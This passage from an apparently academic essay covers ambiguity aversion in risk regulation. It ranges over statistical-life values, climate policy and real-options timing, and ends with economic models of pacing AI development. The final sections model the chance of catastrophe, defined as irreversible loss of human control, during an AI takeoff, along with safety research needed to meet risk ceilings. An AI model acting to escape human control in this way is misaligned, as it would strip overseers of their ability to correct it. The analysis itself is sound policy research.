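(In the second row, the third model keeps its weight of 1% and the regulator is unsure only how to divide the rest between the original two.)

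Minimax regret gave a zero premium only because the rule sets the required benefit halfway between the lowest and highest possible expected harm, and in this example the halfway point happened to equal the best estimate. Once the third model is included, a regulator that minimises regret is stricter than one that uses the smooth model with a coefficient of 1. Under minimax regret, or maxmin with nothing excluded, one scientist with an alarming model can decide the limit, however little credence anyone gives the model. Ambiguity aversion is therefore a reason for a premium, but to set its size, somebody must first decide which models count and how much caution to apply to them. Whether a public regulator should be ambiguity averse at all is a separate question.

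### The value of a statistical life

Regulators often put a money value on safety with the *value of a statistical life*, the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their chance of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, the value is $10 million. Treich (2010), in *The value of a statistical life under ambiguity aversion*, proves that ambiguity aversion raises this value, provided that an extra dollar is worth more to people while they are alive than as a bequest.

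The increase comes from the "dead anyway" effect. The more likely people are to die, the less they expect to need their money, so the more they will pay for safety. Ambiguity aversion acts like an increase in the perceived chance of death. But Treich's numerical example suggests that the effect is too small to justify the large ambiguity premium that environmental policy seems to include.

The formula in Bleichrodt, Courbage and Rey (2019), in *The value of a statistical life under changes in ambiguity*, helps to explain why. For someone who does not care about leaving a bequest, the value of a statistical life is

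*U*(*w*) / [(1 − *p*) *U*′(*w*)]

where *w* is wealth, *U* is the utility of wealth when alive and *p* is the chance of death. Under the smooth model, ambiguity aversion replaces *p* with a higher, adjusted figure. Even if a person treated a 1% risk as 1.9%, the value of a statistical life would rise by less than 1%.

This is consistent with the 36% premium in the running example because the two calculations value different changes. The value of a statistical life concerns a measure that lowers the chance of death by the same amount under every model, so the models' estimates still differ by as much as before. Refusing the new technology removes that difference entirely.

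The same contrast appears between two safety devices for the new technology. One lowers the chance of harm by 0.05 percentage points whichever model is right, and is worth 0.05 per period under expected value, maxmin or exponential weighting. The other halves the chance of harm, so it does the most good if the dangerous model is right. It is worth 0.5 under expected value, 0.68 under maxmin with weights from 30% to 70%, and 0.76 under the smooth model with a coefficient of 1. An ambiguity-averse regulator should pay more than an expected-value regulator would only for measures that work best if the dangerous model is right.

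Treich compared an ambiguous risk with a known one. Bleichrodt and colleagues compared two ambiguous risks, which is closer to most regulatory decisions, and found that more ambiguity can lower the value of a statistical life even for someone averse to ambiguity. In their example, one risk is equally likely to be 20 percentage points above or below its average. The other has the same average and the same 50% chance of being 20 points above it, but could otherwise be 10 or 50 points below. The second risk is more ambiguous, yet a strongly ambiguity-averse person facing it has a lower value of a statistical life than when facing the first.

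The reversal is due to *ambiguity prudence*, a preference for having ambiguity where the risk is low rather than high. The second risk has its extra ambiguity among the low figures. If ambiguity prudence is not too strong, more ambiguity always raises the value. The example requires an average chance of death of at least 50%, so it shows that the reversal is possible, but not that it matters for ordinary risks.

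Bleichrodt and colleagues also point out that people are not always averse to ambiguity. Ellsberg had already suggested that people may seek it when an outcome is unlikely or involves a loss, and later experiments support this. Most safety regulation concerns unlikely losses, so a regulator that wants its premium for ambiguity to reflect public attitudes can't assume that the public favours a premium.

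### The premium on cutting emissions

Millner and colleagues estimate how much ambiguity aversion adds to the value of cutting greenhouse gas emissions. The ambiguity in their study is about climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They gave equal weight to 20 published probability distributions for it and applied the smooth model to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. They then compared business as usual with a policy designed to keep carbon dioxide below twice its pre-industrial level. To measure the policy's gain, they converted each path of consumption into the constant level of consumption per person that would be equally good.

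The result depends heavily on how much damage severe warming does. In one version, warming of 2.5°C costs 1.7% of world output and warming of 5°C costs 25%. With future welfare discounted at 0.1% a year, the climate policy is worth about 20% of consumption without ambiguity aversion and about 45% with it. With DICE's standard damages, 5°C costs only 6.5% of output and ambiguity aversion makes little difference. In an earlier version of the study, *Ambiguity and climate policy*, ambiguity aversion raised the gain under standard damages only from 0.63% to 0.76%, even with an ambiguity coefficient five times as high as the one behind the 45% figure.

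That coefficient, 10, was the top of a range that other economists had derived from laboratory experiments by assuming that people would give up 10% of a gamble's expected value to avoid ambiguity. In the running example, a 10% premium corresponds to a required benefit of 1.10. The premium on climate policy is so much larger under steep damages because the 20 distributions differ most over the chance of extreme warming, and steep damages make small differences in that chance matter hugely for welfare. According to the earlier version of the study, the coefficient is difficult to calibrate and depends on how one scales utility.

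The steep damage curve is itself a guess. Millner and colleagues say that economists extrapolate damages at high temperatures from assumed formulas with essentially no data behind them. They modelled ambiguity in climate sensitivity because no other part of the problem had credible probability estimates, and they treated each damage curve as known. They compared two fixed emissions paths, assuming either that the ambiguity would disappear after 30 years or that it would last for ever. They did not work out the best policy or model gradual learning.

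Millner and colleagues show that ambiguity aversion pushes a decision-maker toward whichever policy narrows the gap in expected utility between the models, which is not always the more cautious-looking policy. Cutting emissions narrows the gap when the ambiguity concerns the climate, because the cuts help most under the models that predict the worst outcomes. If the ambiguity were mainly about the cost of the cuts, ambiguity aversion would favour smaller cuts. Millner and colleagues think that ambiguity about the climate matters much more, since even very expensive cuts would cost far less than catastrophic warming.

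For the same reason, a novelty premium based on ambiguity can turn into a discount. Suppose society already lives with a hazard whose chance of causing harm each period is either 0.1% or 1.9%. A new technology with a known 1% chance would replace it. A regulator using maxmin with weights from 30% to 70% would count the expected harm as 1.36 for the old hazard and 1.0 for the new technology. It should approve the technology even if the change brought no other benefit and cost up to 0.36 per period.

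## Whether a public regulator should be averse to ambiguity

A regulator could follow one of several rules for choosing under ambiguity that would make it stricter with a new technology, or it could ignore them all and set limits by the best estimate. Ellsberg's experiment can't settle which it should do, because people's choices can be mistakes that they regret once someone explains them. Anyone defending a premium for ambiguity has to show that the aversion is reasonable, that officials may act on it when other people live with the results, and that approving the technology is the more ambiguous option, which is less obvious than it looks.

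### Reason or mistake?

In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa answered Ellsberg with an argument based on a coin toss. Most people prefer betting on red (A) to betting on black (B), and prefer betting on black or yellow (D) to betting on red or yellow (C). Suppose a player must choose between two packages. The first gives bet A if a fair coin lands heads and bet D if it lands tails, and the second gives B on heads and C on tails. Someone with these preferences should apparently take the first package. But whatever the colour of the ball, each package wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both offer an even chance of $100.

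A defender of ambiguity aversion can agree that the packages are equally good and still prefer A to B when no coin is tossed. Raiffa needs the independence axiom to infer a preference between the packages from preferences between their parts, and tossing a coin between B and C is the kind of hedge that led Gilboa and Schmeidler to weaken that axiom.

The coin therefore suggests that an ambiguity-averse regulator should not judge each product alone, though it doesn't refute the aversion itself. Suppose two technologies each have a benefit of 1.2. Scientists know that one has a 1.9% chance of harm and the other 0.1%, but not which is which. Under maxmin with weights from 30% to 70%, each has a required benefit of 1.36, so the regulator refuses both. Together they have a benefit of 2.4 and an expected harm of 2.0 under every admissible weight, so refusing both forgoes a net benefit of 0.4 per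 period.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that the typical Ellsberg choices are a mistake. They borrow a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after hearing an analysis of it. They suggest that people learn to avoid unknown odds in ordinary life, where whoever offers a bet may have rigged it, and carry the habit into the laboratory, where nobody can. On this account, the habit is sound only where an opponent can manipulate the odds. A regulator does face such opponents, since a manufacturer may know more than it reveals and may choose which tests to submit. But suspicion of the manufacturer is a reason to raise the best estimate of the risk, and once a regulator has done that, the same suspicion doesn't justify adding a premium for ambiguity.

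The main reply is that relying on a single probability can be irrational too. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) imagine someone about to hear a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites" who doesn't know what either word means. Savage's theory requires this person to have a probability that all cydophines are abordites. Any number would be consistent with the axioms, but insisting on one would mean claiming knowledge the person doesn't have.

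Their more serious example is a health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard set for newborns. The vaccine prevents deaths from a virus but will cause some deaths itself, and nobody knows either probability. Gilboa and colleagues think it would be irrational to pick the probabilities arbitrarily and act on them. The official could follow a default, such as common medical practice, or judge each option by its worst case (maxmin). Both approaches have drawbacks, because defaults encourage a bias toward the status quo and maxmin violates the sure-thing principle. They conclude that sometimes no choice is perfectly rational, and that consistency has to be weighed against being able to justify one's beliefs.

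In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede that their critics exposed real weaknesses in the Bayesian method, which does not explain what makes a belief reasonable. But the complaint about arbitrary numbers also applies to maxmin. A regulator that can't justify a weight of 50% on the dangerous model may find it just as hard to justify a range of 30% to 70%, and the range determines the premium. The defence of ambiguity aversion is strongest when the regulator has almost no evidence. If it can base its weights on the records of a hundred similar chemicals, they are no longer arbitrary, even though the chance of harm from the new one remains ambiguous.

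### Whose aversion counts?

Even if ambiguity aversion is reasonable, a regulator may not be entitled to impose it on others. The usual justification for doing so is democratic. Agencies already value safety by what people will pay for it, so if people will pay more to avoid an ambiguous risk, perhaps agencies should count that too.

In *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, Viscusi, Huber and Bell report three surveys about American drinking water that tested how people respond to poorly understood risks. Each respondent read a short description of a hazard and said whether they would pay a stated sum each year to eliminate it.

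| Hazard | Respondents | Yearly sums offered | Average willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of prescription drugs | 4,462 | $50 to $250 | $157 |
| BPA, a chemical in plastic bottles | 2,797 | $12 to $240 | $159 |
| Atrazine, a weed killer | 812 | $25 to $100 | $147 |

People who weren't sure whether a hazard affected them would still pay a lot. For atrazine, people who thought it put them at risk would pay $229 on average, those who weren't sure would pay $168, and those who thought it didn't would pay $83. For BPA, the averages were $205, $174 and $60.

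Viscusi, Huber and Bell call this an overreaction. If a statistical life is worth $10 million, each average willingness to pay for removing the drugs would be reasonable for a hazard that killed about 5,000 Americans a year, roughly as many as die from injuries at work. Yet a World Health Organization review found that drugs in drinking water are typically at less than a thousandth of the smallest dose that has a medical effect. Willingness to pay also fell as press coverage grew, and respondents in the later surveys were six percentage points less likely to accept a cost of $200.

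The charge is plausible, but the numbers overstate it. The sums were for households, not individuals, and correcting for this would cut the implied deaths by more than half. The descriptions also mentioned birth defects and hormone problems in animals, so people may have been paying to avoid more than death. The atrazine average is higher than any sum the survey offered, so it depends on extrapolation. The surveys also don't isolate ambiguity aversion. Suppose the other two groups' averages were the right values for being at risk and not being at risk. An expected-value maximiser who saw a 58% chance of being at risk from atrazine would then also pay $168.

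Fear creates a further problem for a regulator that wants to follow public attitudes. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) describes an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee in which the median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful electric shock, the figures were $7 and $10. If payments to avoid a feared outcome hardly depend on its probability, a regulator can't use them to work out how much to add for uncertainty about that probability.

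Acting on such fears can also lead to deaths. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, a presidential commission expected the accident to cause less than one case of cancer. Public alarm nevertheless helped stop construction of new American reactors for thirty years, and Zeckhauser and Sunstein think the coal and oil plants used instead surely did more damage to health.

Officials may share the public's attitude to ambiguity. Loïc Berger and Valentina Bosetti found in an experiment at the 2015 Paris climate conference that policymakers were generally averse to it. That helps to predict what governments will do, but an official's own discomfort with unknown odds doesn't justify depriving citizens of a useful product. The case for the premium depends on whether the people affected would still want it after learning what they would give up, which none of these studies tested.

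Randall defends official caution on different grounds. In 1970, Arrow and Lind showed that a government can ignore the risk in its investments when each citizen has only a tiny stake in each one. Economists often argue by analogy that a regulator should be risk neutral. Randall replies that Arrow and Lind did not make this claim about regulation, and that individuals can have a large stake in public health outcomes. People choosing rules without knowing their own circumstances might also prefer to protect those with the worst prospects rather than maximise the average number of healthy years. And if a treatment is barely better than nothing, few people will take it, so the public has an interest in treatments that are clearly better.

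These are reasonable grounds for holding treatments to a high standard, but they apply equally to an old drug with a known risk, so they don't justify a stricter limit for new products. Randall also notes that the public is not always cautious. In experiments, people became less averse to ambiguity, and sometimes preferred it, when the chance of serious harm without action was above about one half. Regulators have partly adapted by giving patients with devastating illnesses easier access to trials of new treatments.

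### When the benefits are ambiguous too

So far the new technology's benefit has been assumed to be known, which is seldom realistic. If the benefit is ambiguous too, the premium can grow, disappear or become a discount. The table shows the best-estimate benefit that a maxmin regulator would require if the weight on each unknown ranges from 30% to 70%.

| What the regulator knows about the benefit | Required best-estimate benefit |
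|---|---|
| Its exact size | 1.36 |
| It may be 0.5 above or below the estimate, for reasons unrelated to the harm | 1.56 |
| It is 0.9 above the estimate if the technology is dangerous and 0.9 below if it is safe | 1.0 |
| It is protection from a hazard as ambiguous as the technology | 1.0 |
| The same protection, after trials have narrowed the technology's chance of harm to 0.6% or 1.4% | 0.85 |

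In the second row, approval brings two kinds of ambiguity, and the regulator assumes the worst about both. In the third row, the technology's power makes it both dangerous and useful. Its net benefit is therefore the same under both models, so the regulator faces no ambiguity about it.

The last two rows of the table resemble the vaccine case. Suppose the virus's risk is either a tenth of its best estimate or 1.9 times that estimate, the same proportions as for the new technology, and the vaccine removes that risk entirely. Babies will face an ambiguous chance of death with or without the vaccine. Ambiguity aversion makes both options look worse by the same proportion, so the official should choose the one with the lower best estimate. If trials have made the vaccine's risk less ambiguous than the virus's, the premium becomes a discount, as it did when a technology with a known risk replaced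 an ambiguous hazard.

These results depend on counting deaths from the virus under refusal. Regulators often set refusal at zero and count the lives saved as a benefit of approval. Under expected value, the two methods always agree. Under maxmin, the second method combines a pessimistic view of the vaccine with an optimistic view of the virus, and the required benefit rises from 1.0 to about 2.1. A regulator could therefore create a large novelty premium just by choosing that baseline. Maxmin applies to the total outcome of each option, so the official should count the virus deaths under refusal.

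### Breaking plans and refusing information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's main objection concerns decisions over time. Their examples use Ellsberg's urn, but the same problem can arise with a drug. Suppose a drug has a benefit of 1.2 per patient and can cause a harm of 100 on the same scale. The chance of harm is 1.9% for people with one variant of a gene and 0.1% for people with the other. Half of patients have each variant, but nobody knows which variant is the vulnerable one, and the regulator considers any probability from 30% to 70% reasonable for either possibility. A patient whose variant is unknown has a 1% chance of harm whichever variant is vulnerable. That risk isn't ambiguous, so the regulator approves the drug for an expected net benefit of 0.2 per patient.

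Now suppose a free test shows which variant each patient has. If the regulator updates every admissible weight by Bayes' rule, after either result it puts the chance that the patient is vulnerable anywhere from 30% to 70%. The worst-case expected harm is 1.36, so the regulator refuses the drug to everyone. A regulator that didn't foresee this might spend 0.1 per patient on supplies and then not use them, which would leave it worse off, whatever the truth, than if it had refused the drug at the start.

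A regulator that did foresee it would decline the free test, and would even sacrifice up to 0.2 per patient to avoid it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that a statistician who chooses not to look at data should be embarrassed. They accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away cigarettes to avoid temptation. But the smoker can't reason away a craving, whereas people can choose and change how they represent uncertainty.

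Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed a solution in which people update their beliefs in whatever way keeps them to their original plan. After the test, the regulator would discard any probability above 61% that the patient is vulnerable, because those probabilities would make it abandon the drug. It would then treat everyone as planned. This is a problem because the regulator's beliefs would then depend on its plan as well as the evidence.

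Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that someone who updates this way can let sunk costs affect later choices. In their example, with the payoffs changed to Ellsberg's $100, a player can pay a fee to make yellow a winning colour. The player then hears whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on red or black. The player pays a fee below $33 and later bets on black, but declines a higher fee and later bets on red. By the time of the bet the fee no longer matters, and the player faces the same choice between red and black in both cases.

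The regulator can also remove the inconsistency by working backward from the last decision and applying the worst case separately at each step. It then anticipates an expected harm of 1.36 after either test result, so it requires a benefit of 1.36 from the start. Its plan and its later choice now agree, but it requires a larger benefit than the drug's known average risk warrants, merely because a test is coming.

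None of these problems arises in the running example, because a higher weight on the dangerous model makes every plan that includes approval worse. A maxmin regulator therefore uses the 70% weight throughout and acts like an expected-value regulator with a more pessimistic estimate. The problems start when different options do worst under different models, as when the test separates patients into two groups whose risks offset each other.

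### Aversion and waiting do not add up

A regulator may be averse to ambiguity and also have a reason to wait for research. In the running example, ambiguity aversion alone adds 0.36 to the required benefit, and the prospect of research before an irreversible approval adds 0.30. With both, the required benefit is 1.58. Adding the two increments would overstate it at 1.66.

| Rule | No research coming | Research will reveal the risk |
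|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1.0 | 1.30 |
| Maxmin, weights from 30% to 70% | 1.36 | 1.58 |
| Maxmin, nothing excluded | 1.9 | 1.9 |

With the 70% weight, approving now is worth 2(*b* − 1.36). Waiting is worth 0.3(*b* − 0.1), because the regulator sees only a 30% chance that the research will clear the technology. The two are equal when the benefit is about 1.58. The premiums overlap because pessimism also makes waiting less attractive. In the bottom row, the regulator sees no chance that the research will clear the technology, so waiting adds nothing to the premium.

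At a benefit of 1.5, an expected-value regulator would approve at once, since approval is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.7. Ambiguity aversion lowers the value of approval to 0.28 and of waiting to 0.42, so an ambiguity-averse regulator would wait, even though it values waiting less than the expected-value regulator does.

Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, found the same pattern for a firm that owns a patent and is deciding when to build a factory. Next period will bring a boom or a slump, and the firm judges each plan by the lowest probability of a boom that it considers plausible. Building now exposes the firm to the whole difference between boom and slump profits, while waiting exposes it to less because it will then build only in a boom. More ambiguity therefore lowers the value of building now by more than it lowers the value of waiting, which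 makes the firm more likely to wait.

Risk also encourages the firm to wait, but for a different reason. If boom profits rise and slump profits fall by the same amount, with known even odds, the patent becomes more valuable because the firm can profit from the boom and stay out of the slump. More ambiguity makes the patent less valuable. A regulator may therefore still have good reason to wait even if it finds that the chance to wait is worth less than it thought.

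### Whether acting ends the ambiguity

Ambiguity aversion doesn't always favour delay. Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, consider an investor who can pay 145 for a project currently worth 100. The project's value rises or falls by half in each of the next two periods, and a payoff one period later counts for a fifth as much. If the odds are even, the investor should buy only after two rises. If the chance of a rise might be as low as a quarter, an ambiguity-averse investor buys after the first rise, because waiting another period looks worth less than buying immediately.

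The result differs from Nishimura and Ozaki's because this investor receives a known value on buying, which ends the ambiguity, while the factory owner still faces ambiguous profits after building. Miao and Wang show that ambiguity hastens an irreversible act if it affects only the value of waiting, and delays the act if it affects only the payoff from acting. If it affects both, there is no general answer. For example, a firm with an ambiguous future will close sooner if it knows what its assets would sell for, but may stay open longer if that is ambiguous too.

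Approving a new technology is like building the factory, since people go on living with the ambiguous risk. Permanently banning a technology already in use is more like buying the project. Suppose the regulator in the running example can impose such a ban now, or allow one more period of use and then decide knowing the risk fully. An expected-value regulator would ban the technology now only if its benefit were below 0.7. A maxmin regulator with weights from 30% to 70% would ban it now if its benefit were below about 1.07. Ambiguity aversion thus makes a regulator slower to approve a technology irreversibly but quicker to ban one irreversibly, and banning it gives up the chance to learn that it is safe.

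A lag between the decision and the payoff can reverse the effect. Delaney (2022), in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, considers investments that pay a lump sum after such a lag. The investor still faces ambiguity during the lag, so if the lag is long enough or the ambiguity great enough, the investor acts later than one who faces neither.

These models assume that people dislike ambiguity when deciding when to act, as they do in Ellsberg's bets. Della Seta, Gryglewicz and Kort (2013), in *Willingness to Wait Under Risk and Ambiguity*, tested this assumption with 76 students at Tilburg University. Each student watched a project grow in value by about 3% a second from €9.80, and could buy it for €10 at any time. But the opportunity had either a 5% or a 10% chance of vanishing each second. One group knew that the two rates were equally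 likely, while another knew nothing about the odds. Each student played thirty rounds and received the payoff from one of them.

Buying the project ended the ambiguity, so the students who didn't know the odds should have bought sooner if they were averse to it. With a typical degree of risk aversion, the model predicted that they would buy at a value of €12.19, compared with €13.94 for those who knew the odds. But after an adjustment for rounds in which the opportunity vanished before they bought, the students who didn't know the odds waited until €15.14 on average, and those who did waited until €13.61. A third group, who knew only that the chance of the higher rate was between 20% and 80%, waited until €13.83, which was not clearly different from the result for those who knew the odds.

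Della Seta and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that each student saw only one version of the game, while earlier experiments had found ambiguity aversion mainly when people compare known and unknown odds side by side. If so, the result may not carry over to a regulator that compares a new technology with an old one. The second is that people with vague prior beliefs put too much weight on new evidence. Every second the opportunity survived was good news, and the students who didn't know the odds may have read too much into it. A regulator with the same tendency would relax too soon after a few years without an accident.

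## Economic models of delaying or slowing AI

Economists have begun to model AI, and their advice ranges from spreading adoption over several decades to launching superintelligence almost at once. They disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what happens while society waits. Society may learn more about the danger or find protection against it, but people whom AI might have saved also die in the meantime. Ambiguity aversion doesn't explain the disagreement, because hardly any of the models give the planner this aversion.

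### When time alone brings the evidence

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy of many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one such as generative AI. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have harmful uses (a "disaster"). If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology.

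If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should use it when

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is what the sector gains now, which is its yearly output with the new technology (*N*) minus its yearly output with the old one (*O*). On the right, *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it arrives if so, and *η* is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracket contains the loss from getting stuck. A stuck sector permanently loses the old technology's output and suffers yearly damage of *δN*, but it still produces *N*. The discount rate is *ρ*, and *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

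Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in how much damage a disaster would do. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology would then be unable to switch back to the old one, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The two technologies start out equally good, but the old one improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. After 30 years without a disaster, the chance of one has fallen to about 5% and the new technology is 20% more productive than the old one. A sector facing damage of twice its output should have adopted by then, while one facing three times its output should still wait. Full adoption takes about 40 years.

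This argument differs somewhat from the one based on quasi-option value. A sector can drop the technology at no cost until a disaster strikes, so adopting it today does not limit later choices, and the condition has no term for future evidence. A technology with a known disaster rate equal to *μλ* would face the same test today. Uncertainty about AI's risk therefore does not make the planner stricter. It does allow a long record without a disaster to lower the estimate, and more sectors then pass the test.

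If the new technology improved by 3.8% a year, full adoption would take almost 60 years. The first sectors would adopt after about 9 years instead of 18, because the benefits would build up faster. But after 30 years only 14% of sectors would be using the technology, compared with 29% in the slower case. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, since an AI that writes better can also produce more convincing disinformation. At a discount rate of 4%, permanent damage that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times the first year's damage, compared with 500 times if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth also makes the future more valuable, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of its total value.

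The result depends heavily on the damage never being repaired. In the faster case, damage 200 years after the disaster still counts two-thirds as much as damage in the first year. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth speeds up adoption when the damage is smaller than the sector's output.

Companies left to themselves would adopt too early, because they bear only part of the damage. In one version of the example, damage in the worst sector is five times a company's output, but the company takes into account only about 2.2 times its output, and full adoption comes more than a decade too early. A tax on use could correct this if the government set it separately for each sector. If the government can't do that, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date.

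### When people learn only by using AI

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that delay looks much less attractive if harm can be discovered only through use. In the model, a planner chooses in each of two periods how widely to adopt AI, from not at all to everywhere. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* per period and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage *d*. The chance of discovering a real harm in the first period equals the share adopted, so full adoption is certain to reveal it.

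Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 3 and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. A planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI if the chance of harm was below 33%, the point at which the benefit equals the expected damage. If adoption is reversible, learning by use raises that threshold to

(1 + *β*)*b*/(*d* + *βb*) = 1.9/3.9, or 49%

where *β* is the discount factor. As in the running example, it can be worth accepting an expected loss in the first period for the chance of finding that the technology is harmless. (The January 2024 draft by Gans prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would give 90%, but the algebra in the draft leads to a plus.)

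If adoption is irreversible, full adoption is best only if the chance of harm is 21% or less. Above that, the planner should begin with partial adoption, at 78% of full scale if the chance of harm is 25% and at half scale if it is 33%. Up to about 37%, even a planner who would refuse AI if learning were impossible should start on a small scale to find out more.

The table compares these results with those under what Gans calls "lab learning", the learning by waiting that Acemoglu and Lensman assume. It assumes that research is certain to find any harm before the second period.

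| Source of evidence | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| None | Full adoption up to 33% | Full adoption up to 33% |
| Research | Full adoption up to 33%, otherwise wait | Full adoption up to 21%, otherwise wait |
| Use | Full adoption up to 49%, otherwise none | Full adoption up to 21%, partial up to about 37%, otherwise none |

When adoption is irreversible, the threshold for adopting everywhere at once is the same whether learning comes from research or from use, as in the example with 100 sites. If partial adoption were impossible, the threshold with learning by use would return to 33%, as in the running example, where irreversible adoption with learning by use carried no premium.

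The 49% figure holds only if full adoption reveals every real harm within one period. If adoption revealed a harm only half the time, the threshold would fall to about 40%. If it did so only one time in ten, the threshold would be about 34%, barely above the threshold without learning. The case for speeding up is therefore weak for harms that take a long time to appear.

The case for adopting AI early to learn about it is also weaker when a government can limit the damage afterward, for example by retraining workers or improving cybersecurity. When adoption is reversible, early use is worthwhile as an experiment because it lets the planner avoid a net loss of *d* − *b* in the second period. If mitigation cuts the damage from 3 to 2, that net loss halves, and so does the value of the experiment. Gans concludes that mitigation and rapid adoption for the sake of learning are substitutes, although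 mitigation still makes AI more attractive overall.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose staged trials for AI. The regulator first decides whether to release an algorithm immediately or test it in a sandbox. After a test, the regulator either releases the algorithm to the public or withdraws it. They find that this procedure achieves the best outcome for society, while a tax equal to the expected harm does not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe their beliefs.

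### A speed limit when the company knows more

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator that may not know which kind of learning it faces or what the developer has already learned. In each period, the developer decides how far to scale up a technology that it can never scale back down. The technology is either good or bad, and evidence about which may come from operating on a larger scale, from the passage of time, or only from the two together. The developer sees everything the regulator sees and perhaps more. It also wants to expand more than society would like, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

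The regulator first works out how quickly it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It then sets that path as a cap, which it adjusts as it learns. The company may do as it likes within the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an *adaptive speed limit*.

In the earlier example with 100 sites and a benefit of 1.2, a regulator in full control would license one site in the first period and the other 99 only if the pilot showed the technology to be safe. This plan is worth about 0.55. As a speed limit, it allows the company one site now and up to 100 later if the results are good. If the company knows no more than the regulator, it uses every site it is allowed and society gets the 0.55. If it has private evidence of danger and would bear enough of the harm to be deterred, it uses fewer, which is even better for society.

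Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no scheme of taxes and caps has a better worst case, across every way the company might learn and every preference that fits their description. If the company has no extra information, the regulator can't do better than the path it would have chosen itself. The harder part of the proof shows that extra information never makes the outcome worse. A company keener than society to expand will slow down only if the evidence is bad enough to worry even the company, and society then gains from the slower pace.

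The policy must also be one the regulator will want to keep. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy *time-consistent* if the regulator never reaches a point where another policy for the remaining periods would do at least as well in every case and better in some. For example, a lower tax for companies that scale up further could push a company toward the limit even when its own evidence favors stopping, so the regulator would later want to withdraw the tax break. If the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that also gives the worst-case guarantee for every such company.

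Despite the guarantee, the regulator can still set the wrong cap if it badly misjudges the probability that the technology is bad or the harm it would cause. The cap also holds back a company that has private evidence that the technology is safe. And because the model has only one company, it leaves out the risk that slowing one company lets a less careful rival take the lead.

### Time to make AI safer

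In these models, waiting changes what people know about the danger but not the danger itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo mention that time may also allow safety research or new laws to reduce the harm, and they say their results would still hold in that case. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes this reduction in harm the main reason to wait. In Gan's model, extra time is valuable even if nobody learns more about the risk, provided that safety research is productive enough, but nobody has measured how productive it is.

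Gan uses a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that has proposed ways to pace AI development. The example covers a "takeoff period", from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. In the example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe, which Gan defines as an irreversible loss of human control.

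The danger has two sources. *State hazard* is the danger of operating a model of a given capability, and it accumulates with every month of use. *Step hazard* is the danger of moving to a stronger model, and it accumulates with each gain in capability, however long that gain takes. The total hazard per month is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × *e*^(−*S*)

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding up the monthly hazard gives a cumulative hazard *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). A 75% chance corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39.

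Slowing AI development by itself makes catastrophe more likely, because the same steps take more months. In Gan's scenario, half of the full-speed hazard is state hazard, which accumulates over time. If every stage took twice as long and safety research achieved nothing in the extra time, the state hazard would double, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to about 88%. A delay reduces the risk only if safety research removes more hazard than the extra months add.

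### A monthly ceiling and a deadline

The AI Futures Project suggests, as one option, that assessors limit the existential risk from each leading company to 1% a month. It also estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted, so the leader can't wait indefinitely. Gan asks whether a regulator that doesn't yet know how productive safety research is can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a 12-month limit on delay. The ceiling in the scenario is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or 4.9% in total.

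Without any safety research, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times that ceiling, so safety knowledge has to halve it almost six times. Gan assumes that a month of safety research at its usual 5% of computing power removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Because returns diminish, using all computing power for safety would multiply this effect by less than 20, and each halving would still take 2.9 months. Meeting the ceiling therefore takes at least 17 of the 30 months available (18 of full-speed development plus 12 of delay). If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. With a ceiling of exactly 1% per company, the minimum productivity would be about 64% of what Gan assumes.

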